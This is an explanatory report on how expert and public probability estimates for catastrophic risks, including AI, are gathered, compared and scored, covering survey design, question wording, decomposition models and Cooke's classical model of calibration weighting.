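Under business as usual, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and competition between developers or states (16.6%). With pragmatic mitigations, they still put all 24 above 5%.

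LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a seventieth of the 21.5% average that Saeri and colleagues report, but the two panels may not disagree much. Saeri and colleagues' top level of harm starts at only 1 million deaths, and financial or political harm can also reach it. A few very worried experts can also pull up an average much more than a median.

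A different LEAP question is closer to the Delphi study's. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% probability by then. That is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than 1 million. Either the Delphi panel was more pessimistic, or many of its members were thinking of the intangible harms that LEAP's question leaves out.

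Nobody can combine the 24 risks into a total either, because they overlap heavily and one disaster could count under several headings. If 18 of them had a 10% chance each, the other six had 5%, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 89%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single figure.

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", that 10% is only a convenient reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. Their 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, whereas the interval for super-eruptions describes uncertainty about how often eruptions happen. If every expert in a survey shared the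 same mistaken belief, the survey would produce a very narrow interval around a wrong answer.

### Who answers the questions

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed many more AI researchers. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 results are the best known. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five major conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 for about 15 minutes' work. 2,778 people, or 15%, took part.

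The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered AI advances in general, another only a failure to control advanced AI, and the third AI advances within 100 years. The median was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for each of the others. This makes little sense as a set of beliefs, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and uses several wordings so that readers can see this.

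The 5% reflects concern among many respondents, not just a few pessimists. In their journal article, Katja Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

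These figures are still not comparable with those from the XPT or LEAP, because two of the three versions have no deadline and a permanent loss of human control could satisfy all three without killing anybody. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that headlines in January 2024 described the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts acknowledges not knowing how much of the 5% refers to extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

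A more common complaint is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. On the arithmetic alone, this could matter a great deal. If 15% of those invited took part and half of them gave a probability of at least 5%, the survey directly establishes that view for only about 7.5% of those invited, and the views of the other 85% are unknown.

AI Impacts has good reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects also gave a median of 5%, which nearly rules out the idea that safety campaigners produced the result. Researchers who find the subject silly may still have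 ignored the invitation, although few people would have known from the email that the survey would raise it.

Asking researchers what worries them most about AI doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one of the surveys that seem to show researchers aren't very concerned about extinction. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" A smaller problem with this survey is that only 4% of those invited responded, as AI Impacts points out.

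Support for a policy also doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. One of them might favour a pause because they see a 1% risk of catastrophe, while another might see a 10% risk and still oppose a pause because they expect great benefits.

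The choice of respondents can change the answer more than the wording of the question does. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, five times the AI Impacts median for a very similar outcome. The higher estimate may reflect selection, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on reducing it, or expertise, since they also know more about it than most people. A survey can't separate these two explanations. Volcanology has less of this problem because people can choose to study volcanoes without believing that an eruption will soon destroy civilisation.

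### Where the surveys fall short

The table compares the six projects with what organisers of natural-hazard panels try to do.

| Project | Same panel for all hazards | Ranges or single numbers | Calibration questions used as weights | Probability training | Recruitment and response | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-hazard panels | No, one hazard each | Usually ranges | Only in the classical model | Usually | Small, mixed panels; 10 of 17 accepted at Yucca Mountain | Questions, answers and reasons |
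| XPT | Yes, but with a different procedure for pathogens | Single probabilities for catastrophes | No | Superforecasters had long practice | Outreach and advertising; 169 took part | Questions, medians and summaries of arguments |
| LEAP, ninth wave | AI and all causes together | Single probabilities for catastrophes | No | Superforecasters had long practice | Standing panel | Questions, medians and analysis of reasons |
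| Saeri and colleagues | AI only | Probabilities for five levels of harm | No | Guidance on the scale of harm | 272 experts, many of them also co-authors | Full data |
| AIRO | AI and all causes together, with separate questions on biological and cyber harms | Single probabilities, with the spread between models | No | Does not apply | Four leading models from two companies | Forecasts from each model |
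| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI only | Single probabilities | No | None | 15% of about 20,000 | Questions and distributions of answers |
| RAND | No panel | Rates where research supplies them | No | Does not apply | Review by the research team | Reasoning and sources |

Natural-hazard practice offers no model for the first column. Volcanologists estimate eruptions and astronomers estimate impacts, and neither group normally has to rank its hazard against the other's. A comparison with AI needs people who will estimate the risk from every hazard, or at least a way to link several specialist panels. LEAP's organisers could easily arrange this by adding separate questions on nuclear war, natural pandemics, engineered pandemics, asteroids and eruptions to a future wave. Forecasters who know little about volcanoes could first read a page on eruption rates, as the Yucca Mountain experts read a common set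 of evidence.

Pathogens would still need special treatment, because the XPT organisers' worry about dangerous ideas was reasonable. One solution is to ask about every hazard in the same short survey, without asking for written reasons, and also hold a full discussion of the hazards that are safe to discuss. Analysts could then compare AI and pandemic forecasts collected in the same way, and use the AI forecasts to see how much discussion tends to change an answer.

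Ranges are slightly harder to introduce into AI surveys because whether AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is a yes-or-no question, and a single probability already expresses an expert's uncertainty about it. An expert can give a 90% range for a quantity, such as the length of a dike, so it makes more sense to ask for ranges on the quantities behind the forecast, like the number of people that the worst AI disaster before 2050 will kill. Saeri and colleagues' scale comes closest to this. If they added levels at 10 million, 100 million and 800 million deaths, and separated deaths from financial losses, their panel's answers would give several points on an exceedance curve for AI.

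The Yucca Mountain organisers also gave their experts equal weight, so the AI surveys' lack of performance weights has a precedent in natural-hazard practice. But the AI surveys' organisers could easily collect performance scores and let readers see whether they matter. LEAP's organisers already ask questions whose answers will soon be known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one about measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For the longest task that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

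That question would need some care as a test. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, and METR published a result for a newer model on 8 May, so people who answered after that could have known more than those who answered earlier. An analyst would have to account for the date of each answer or keep the survey open for less time. The cybercrime questions in LEAP's ninth wave avoid this problem because the FBI will publish the losses for 2026 only after the year ends. But the median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, so the analyst would first need to decide which scenario was closer to what happened.

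Training also takes little time. Half an hour of practice with feedback would be too much for the 15-minute AI Impacts survey, but it would add little to a project like the XPT, which took months. AI Impacts already does the equivalent of a dry run by having test respondents talk through the questions aloud, so the team can learn how they interpret each one.

Saeri and colleagues set a good standard by releasing all their data. They also say that some panellists may work for organisations with an interest in AI, and that the bank that funded the study reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. But their experts answered anonymously, so readers can't check whether those with a financial interest in AI answered differently. The Yucca Mountain experts put their names to their estimates, but that is harder to ask of someone whose employer builds AI systems. Organisers could instead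 publish each expert's type of employer beside their answers, without giving names.

Recruitment will be the hardest gap to close. AI Impacts spends about $100,000 on payments to respondents to get a 15% response rate. It suggests paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If researchers who would take part only for a large fee gave the same median estimate, there would be little reason to worry that the people who reply are unrepresentative. If their median were 0.5%, the headline figure would have to be lowered.

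## Asking about very small probabilities

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 members of the public and found that changing how they asked for a probability could lower the answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands. According to Williams, the respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and US. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the tournament's superforecasters and 6% for its experts.

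In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in X in "1 in X".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, with examples | Size of the drop |
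|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The 5% estimate may well be too high, but 1 in 15 million is almost certainly too low. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but the 1 in 15 million answer, given in odds, is over a thousand times lower than the mammal rate, and it also has to cover nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

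AI's share of the risk hardly changed, though. Based on the medians, it was 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. People may have a fairly stable idea of how two risks compare even if they have little idea how large either one is.

### Odds or examples

The follow-up survey both switched from percentages to odds and added examples, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. People may associate percentages with elections and odds with lotteries, or respondents may have inferred from the examples that the organisers expected a tiny number.

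A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the number format. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see more common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five. A full test also needs a group that sees rare events as odds and one that sees common events as percentages. If only the examples matter, both groups that see rare events will give low answers.

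An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but another reader replied that even a thousandfold drop among superforecasters would matter enormously. It would lower their estimate for extinction by AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Their median for extinction from natural causes was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. If that figure didn't change, the risk from AI would fall from 88 times the natural risk to about an eleventh of it.

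The estimate for a natural hazard might well stay the same however the survey question is worded, because it rests on the record of eruptions and impacts. Question wording is therefore more likely to distort a comparison between AI and a hazard with a physical record than a comparison between two judgements collected in the same way. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, quote the institute's research director as admitting that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

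### Why the answers go wrong

Many people round a small probability to zero. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a survey that asked people to write in the percentage chance of humanity dying out within 50 years. The median answer was 1% and the mean 8%, but the most common answer was 0, given by 134 of 395 people. Some of them may have meant that extinction was impossible, and others that its probability was well below 1%. Between 3% and 6% of the answers to the XPT's main extinction questions were also zeros, mostly from superforecasters.

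Forms that accept only whole percentages force people to round. Suppose ten experts all believe that a hazard has a 0.04% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. If six of them enter 0 and four enter 1%, the median is zero and the mean is 0.4%, ten times what they all believe.

People can also give a small probability too much weight once someone draws their attention to it. CHIBE's podcast page *Not by a Long Shot* introduces the psychologist Craig Fox's research on this tendency, which builds on work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Some research of this kind concerns choices between gambles, where people may overweight a probability without misjudging it, as when someone who knows the odds overpays for a lottery ticket. But a vivid description can also make an event seem likelier. A survey that spends three pages on how AI could kill people and one line on eruptions will probably raise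 estimates for AI relative to eruptions, so the descriptions should be about equally long and detailed.

Anchoring happens when people's answers shift towards a number they have just seen. The XPT's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 3%, which fits anchoring, but the superforecasters had the same briefing and their median was 0.38%. The list therefore can't explain the difference between the groups unless it influenced the experts much more. The organisers could measure its effect by giving half the panel a briefing without the estimates.

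### Better ways to ask

The simplest remedy is to keep the odds and choose the reference events more carefully:

> A fair coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing on tails. The chance of five tails in a row is about 1 in 30, of ten about 1 in 1,000, and of twenty about 1 in a million. What is the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100? Answer as 1 in X.

These examples cover likely and unlikely events without favouring either. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a related aid, a score equal to minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability. Each extra point means an event is ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, and winning a large lottery jackpot scores 8.1. On this scale, the public's median estimate for extinction moved from 1.3 to 7.2.

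Comparisons with everyday events can mislead as well as help. The scale gives 5.4, or about 1 in 250,000, for being struck by lightning. This is close to the XPT's 1 in 300,000, but it covers all strikes in one year, while the XPT's figure covers only deaths over a lifetime. Reference events also haven't been shown to improve accuracy. The public survey shows only that odds and examples used together can have a huge effect on people's answers.

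A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking for an order of magnitude before a precise figure:

> Is the probability above 1 in 10, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or lower? Where in that range is it?

This makes the expert decide whether the risk is nearer 1% or 0.01% before choosing between 1% and 2%. The comment reports no trial of the idea, but risk analysts already use something similar. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts AI risks into bands spanning orders of magnitude. The choice of bands may itself anchor the answers, because people often avoid the ends of a list. An organiser could check for this by giving half the panel a list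 that continues down to 1 in a billion.

The same comment mentions comparative judgements, which suit a cross-hazard panel particularly well:

> Which is more likely to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, AI or an engineered pandemic? How many times more likely?

In the XPT, participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks, which indirectly supports this approach. If one expert gives 10% for AI and 2% for pandemics, and another gives 0.5% and 0.1%, they differ by a factor of 20 on each hazard but agree that AI is five times as likely. Some of that difference may come from a habit of using large or small numbers, and some may come from a real disagreement about how fragile civilisation is. The ratio removes both, which is a drawback for anyone who needs the absolute risk.

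Comparing risks directly won't make experts agree, either. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Existential catastrophe and extinction differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a large reversal.

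Ratios can also link estimates of AI risk to the physical record. If an expert thinks AI is 50 times as likely as a super-eruption to kill a tenth of humanity, the earlier illustrative figure of 0.04% for super-eruptions implies 2% for AI. The higher figure of 0.2% would imply 10%, so all the doubt about famine after an eruption would carry over to the AI estimate.

Organisers can check whether each person's answers are consistent. An expert who considers AI twice as likely as a pandemic, and a pandemic 30 times as likely as an eruption, should consider AI 60 times as likely as an eruption. If the expert says 500 when asked directly, they should reconsider at least one answer. Organisers can also compare answers for different dates. One XPT participant recalled teammates who had put a higher probability on an event by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. An online form could have flagged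 the error immediately.

Another check compares the parts with the total:

> What is the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100? What are the probabilities for AI, nuclear war, pandemics, natural disasters and anything else?

The probability of a catastrophe from any cause can't be smaller than the probability from the likeliest single cause, or larger than the sum of the probabilities for all causes. For a global catastrophe, the XPT superforecasters' medians for separate causes add up to about 8%, close to their median of 9% for any cause. For extinction, the separate medians add up to only 0.47%, against 1% for any cause. The difference may come from causes that the organisers didn't list, but medians also don't have to add up to the median total, so organisers should check each person's answers separately. If Saeri and colleagues had asked for a total, only the lower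 limit would have been a useful check, because their 24 estimates add up to more than 100%.

Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. The public's medians pass this test in both formats, since 2% is less than 5% and 1 in 30 million is less than 1 in 15 million.

Analysts can also ask for a rate instead of a tiny probability. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures severe enough to prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. At that limit, an aircraft flying continuously would average one such failure every 114,155 years, and a fleet of 20,000 would average about one every six years. Rates make sense for aircraft failures and eruptions, which can happen many times, but less sense for extinction or for an AI risk that may change every year.

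A number of deaths is often more suitable:

> How many people will the deadliest AI disaster before 2050 kill? Give a number that you think has a 50% chance of being too low, one with a 5% chance, and one with a 1% chance.

Asking experts what death toll has a given probability of being exceeded produces points on an exceedance curve, and the experts can compare their answers with past disasters. But if the probability of at least 800 million deaths is 0.04%, and the experts were asked only about higher probabilities, all their answers will fall below 800 million. The analyst will then have to extrapolate or ask about a rarer outcome.

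Asking how likely a catastrophe would be if a smaller disaster happened can bring the probability back into a familiar range. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median forecasts for an AI-caused global catastrophe by then were 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Dividing these by 62% suggests a 2% to 8% chance that AI also causes a global catastrophe by 2050 if the smaller event happens. This estimate is rough because the 62% forecast was not conditional on either speed of progress. Asking experts for the conditional probability directly would avoid that problem and let them explain what would turn the smaller event into a global catastrophe.

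### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

Decomposition extends this idea to a chain of events. Four steps with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% give a final probability of 0.03%, although nobody had to estimate anything below 5%. Engineers have worked this way for decades. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure.

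Wisakanto and colleagues' formula for AI has three steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI use more detailed models, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. The models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. As an example with invented numbers, 20 groups making five attempts each per year, with a 2% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, would do an average of $100 million of damage a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the average would rise to $400 million.

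Experts estimate a range for each of these quantities, using a version of the IDEA protocol. A computer then draws values from the ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible damage. Readers should be able to see whether two experts disagree about the attackers or about the technology. Murray and colleagues admit that they have little data to check the results against, but think the absence of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper limit for that risk. They don't claim that the method suits harms that build up gradually through society, such as disruption to jobs.

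A product covers only the routes that somebody thought of. Suppose a model covers one route to catastrophe, with a probability of 0.6%, and misses two others, with probabilities of 0.4% and 0.5%. If the routes are independent, the true total is about 1.5%, two and a half times the model's estimate. Jackson and colleagues consider this a serious problem for AI because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail in an open-ended environment, as engineers usually can for a reactor. Murray and colleagues select representative scenarios because they can't model them all. Adding an "other routes" category would be honest, but its probability would have to come from unaided judgement.

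Ignoring the connections between steps can bias the result in either direction. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same monitoring software, the second might fail in 60% of the cases where the first does, so they would fail together 6% of the time.

The bias goes the other way when an early accident makes people more careful. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a deadly AI accident and a 20% chance that developers continue without stronger controls. Multiplying them gives 10%. But if an accident would frighten governments into acting, the chance that developers continue that way after one might be only 5%, and the correct answer would be 2.5%.

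Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is exact if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, as Wisakanto and colleagues' formula requires. Experts don't always estimate them that way, and Jackson and colleagues note that some simple models treat the steps as independent. Bayesian networks can represent how the steps depend on each other, but they need many more estimates, which experts find difficult to supply.

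The final estimate also depends on how many steps the catastrophe is broken into. One XPT participant suspected that people who can't imagine a step clearly choose a probability near 50%. Someone who puts 60% on each of six steps gets 4.7% overall, which looks like a considered estimate of AI risk. With ten steps, they would get 0.6%. An organiser can test for this by breaking the same catastrophe into different numbers of steps for different experts.

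Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that uncertainty about each step makes low-risk worlds likelier than most people think. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and each is equally likely, independently of the others, to have a probability of 1% or 99%. In seven cases out of eight, at least one step has the low probability, so the risk is below 1%. In the eighth case, the risk is 97%. The typical case is much safer than the average, as Bates says, but the overall probability of catastrophe is still 12.5%, and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should normally use that figure.

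### A misreported question in LEAP

Even with a careful panel, organisers can report the answer to one question as the answer to another. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally reported the average forecast for rapid progress, 23% of panellists, as a 23% probability of that scenario.

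Asking people to predict what share of experts will say an event has happened doesn't measure how probable they think the event is. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) illustrates this with an Icelandic volcano. If someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted, the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. A person who thinks an eruption is only slightly more likely than not might therefore reasonably answer 100%.

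With AI progress, the panel may also disagree about what happened. An expert might see a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 85% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share they expect is then about 35%, but the most likely share is 20%. They could defend either answer, but neither matches the 23% chance they give to rapid progress.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design because the panel's later vote lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts. That is an advantage, since nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. But the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. By 2 December 2025, less than three weeks after Bouchard's first post, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23%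 of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the correction couldn't show which question each panellist had answered.

The same design would be much worse for a rare catastrophe. Suppose an expert puts its probability at 0.1%, but expects 2% of a future panel to report by mistake that it has happened. The expected share of votes would be about 2.1%, about 20 times the expert's estimate. Organisers who want a result they can score should first ask experts for their own probability, then separately ask them to predict the panel's vote. Before the survey opens, organisers should also have a few people explain in their own words what their numbers mean.

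## Scoring experts on calibration questions

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed in the late 1980s, uses calibration questions to decide which experts' answers to trust. Analysts have since used it in more than 80 studies.

Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, used it to forecast how many infections in four European countries would resist particular antibiotics. In interviews, experts answered 30 target questions about resistance rates as late as 2026 and ten calibration questions about similar rates. The correct answers to the calibration questions came from European surveillance data, and none of the experts reported looking anything up.

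According to Hanea and Nane, the best calibration questions come from the same subject as the target questions and have answers that will become public soon after the survey. Questions from a neighbouring subject, or whose answers the analyst already has, are usually easier to find. Calibration questions should require judgement as well as memory, because the target questions do. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane think that a panel meeting for at least a day should answer 15 or more.

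### The statistical accuracy score

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of M calibration questions. These three numbers divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the percentiles are right, the expected shares of true values in these intervals, from lowest to highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst then looks up the true values and finds the share that fell in each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The following statistic measures how far s is from p:

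statistic = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

It is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. An interval that contains no true values adds nothing to the sum.

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, since the four shares add up to 1 and any three determine the fourth. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

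Here are the results for three imaginary volcanologists who each answered ten calibration questions. The first four columns of numbers show how many true values fell in each interval.

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistic | Statistical accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
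| Carla | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Carla's statistic comes from this calculation:

20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 15.0

Six of the ten true values fell outside Carla's 90% ranges. A calibrated expert would average one, and would do this badly only about once in 500 tests.

Ana's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in each outer interval. It is not strong evidence that Ana is well calibrated, since two of the ten true values fell outside Ana's ranges. If Ana answered 100 questions and the same share of true values fell in each interval, the score would drop to about 0.03.

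### The information score

Well-calibrated ranges can still be useless, as in the example of the mountain heights, so the classical model also measures how much each answer narrows things down. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's percentiles, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. The expert's percentiles cut this range into four pieces. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that these pieces cover, the score is:

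information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Suppose the quantity is a percentage and the full range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread the probability evenly over the range and scores zero. The answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width of the 90% range roughly doubles the score here. The answers 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15. Their 90% range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, but the score is as high because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

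An expert's information score is the average of their scores on all the questions. It depends partly on the rest of the panel. If a colleague gives an absurdly high 95th percentile, the full range grows and everyone else's answers look narrower. When answers to a question span more than four powers of ten, as estimates of death tolls easily could, analysts usually do the calculation on a logarithmic scale.

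### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores to get a combined score. Experts with a statistical accuracy score below a chosen cut-off get a combined score of zero. An expert's weight is their combined score divided by the total for the panel:

weight = combined score ÷ sum of all combined scores

We assume that Ana, Ben and Carla have information scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. These values are plausible because Hanea and Nane found scores from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in early studies.

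| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Ben | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.585 | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Carla | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.3% | 0 |

Carla gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, even without a cut-off. Cooke intended this result. Statistical accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

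The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for each target question. Suppose Ana's distribution gives a 10% chance that the next eruption's ash column will rise above 20 kilometres, Ben's gives 30% and Carla's gives 80%. The performance-weighted average is about 18%, compared with 40% under equal weighting.

The cut-off doesn't have to be 0.05. The theory behind the model requires some cut-off to encourage honest answers, but doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually try each expert's statistical accuracy score as the cut-off. They score each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose pool has the highest combined score. For the three volcanologists, this means comparing a pool of all three, a pool of Ana and Ben, and Ana alone.

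This procedure often gives weight to very few experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, and in at least 12 of them a single expert got all the weight. This may be hard to justify to the rest of the panel, or to officials who expected a range of views.

Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight can still be valuable. In one ice-sheet study, only two experts had any weight, but when the analysts removed one of the zero-weight experts entirely, the pool's statistical accuracy score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, because everyone's answers help set the full range for each question. Still, this is a much smaller contribution than most experts would expect to make.

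### Why 0.83 against 0.39 means little

Ana and Ben's results come from an example by Hanea and Nane in which two experts give the same 90% ranges. Their medians also match, except on four questions where the lower-scoring expert's median is exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so these four answers change that expert's counts in the two middle intervals from 4 and 4 to 6 and 2, which results in less than half the other expert's score.

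Even without this quirk, a score of 0.39 is not a sign of bad calibration. If perfectly calibrated experts answered many questions, their scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 39% would score below 0.39. The chi-square curve is also only a rough approximation for ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. A gap like Ben and Carla's is much more meaningful.

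The formula for the weights is inconsistent with this advice. With the information scores assumed above, Ana gets 59% of the weight and Ben 41%. If Ben had also scored 0.83, Ben would get 60% and Ana 40%. A difference that specialists in the method consider meaningless can therefore change whether Ana or Ben has more influence.

*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) used simulations to work out how many questions it takes to tell a well-calibrated expert from an overconfident one. It compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert had a 24% chance of getting the higher score on five questions and a 14% chance on ten. It took about 20 questions to separate the two reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contained the true value 80% of the time was hard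 to distinguish from a perfectly calibrated one even on 50 questions.

A single question can also change the weights a lot. In a study of how pollutants spread through the air, experts answered 23 calibration questions, and two experts received all the weight, 77% and 23%. When Cooke removed one question at a time and recalculated, the first expert's weight varied from 41% to 100%.

The test also assumes that the calibration questions are independent. If ten questions are about this year's crop yields in neighbouring countries, a single drought could push most of the true values below an expert's 5th percentiles, even if the expert had judged the chance of a drought correctly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that the usual calculation gives well-calibrated experts bad scores too often when questions are linked in this way, and derives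 a correction. Until analysts adopt a correction like this, they should choose questions as varied as possible.

### How experts score in practice

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. In Hanea and Nane's data from studies before 2006, 73% of the 322 experts had statistical accuracy scores below 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, only about 5% would have scored so low. Studies since 2006 have had better funding and more careful designs, but the results are much the same. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 530 experts from 49 of these newer studies, and about three quarters scored below 0.05.

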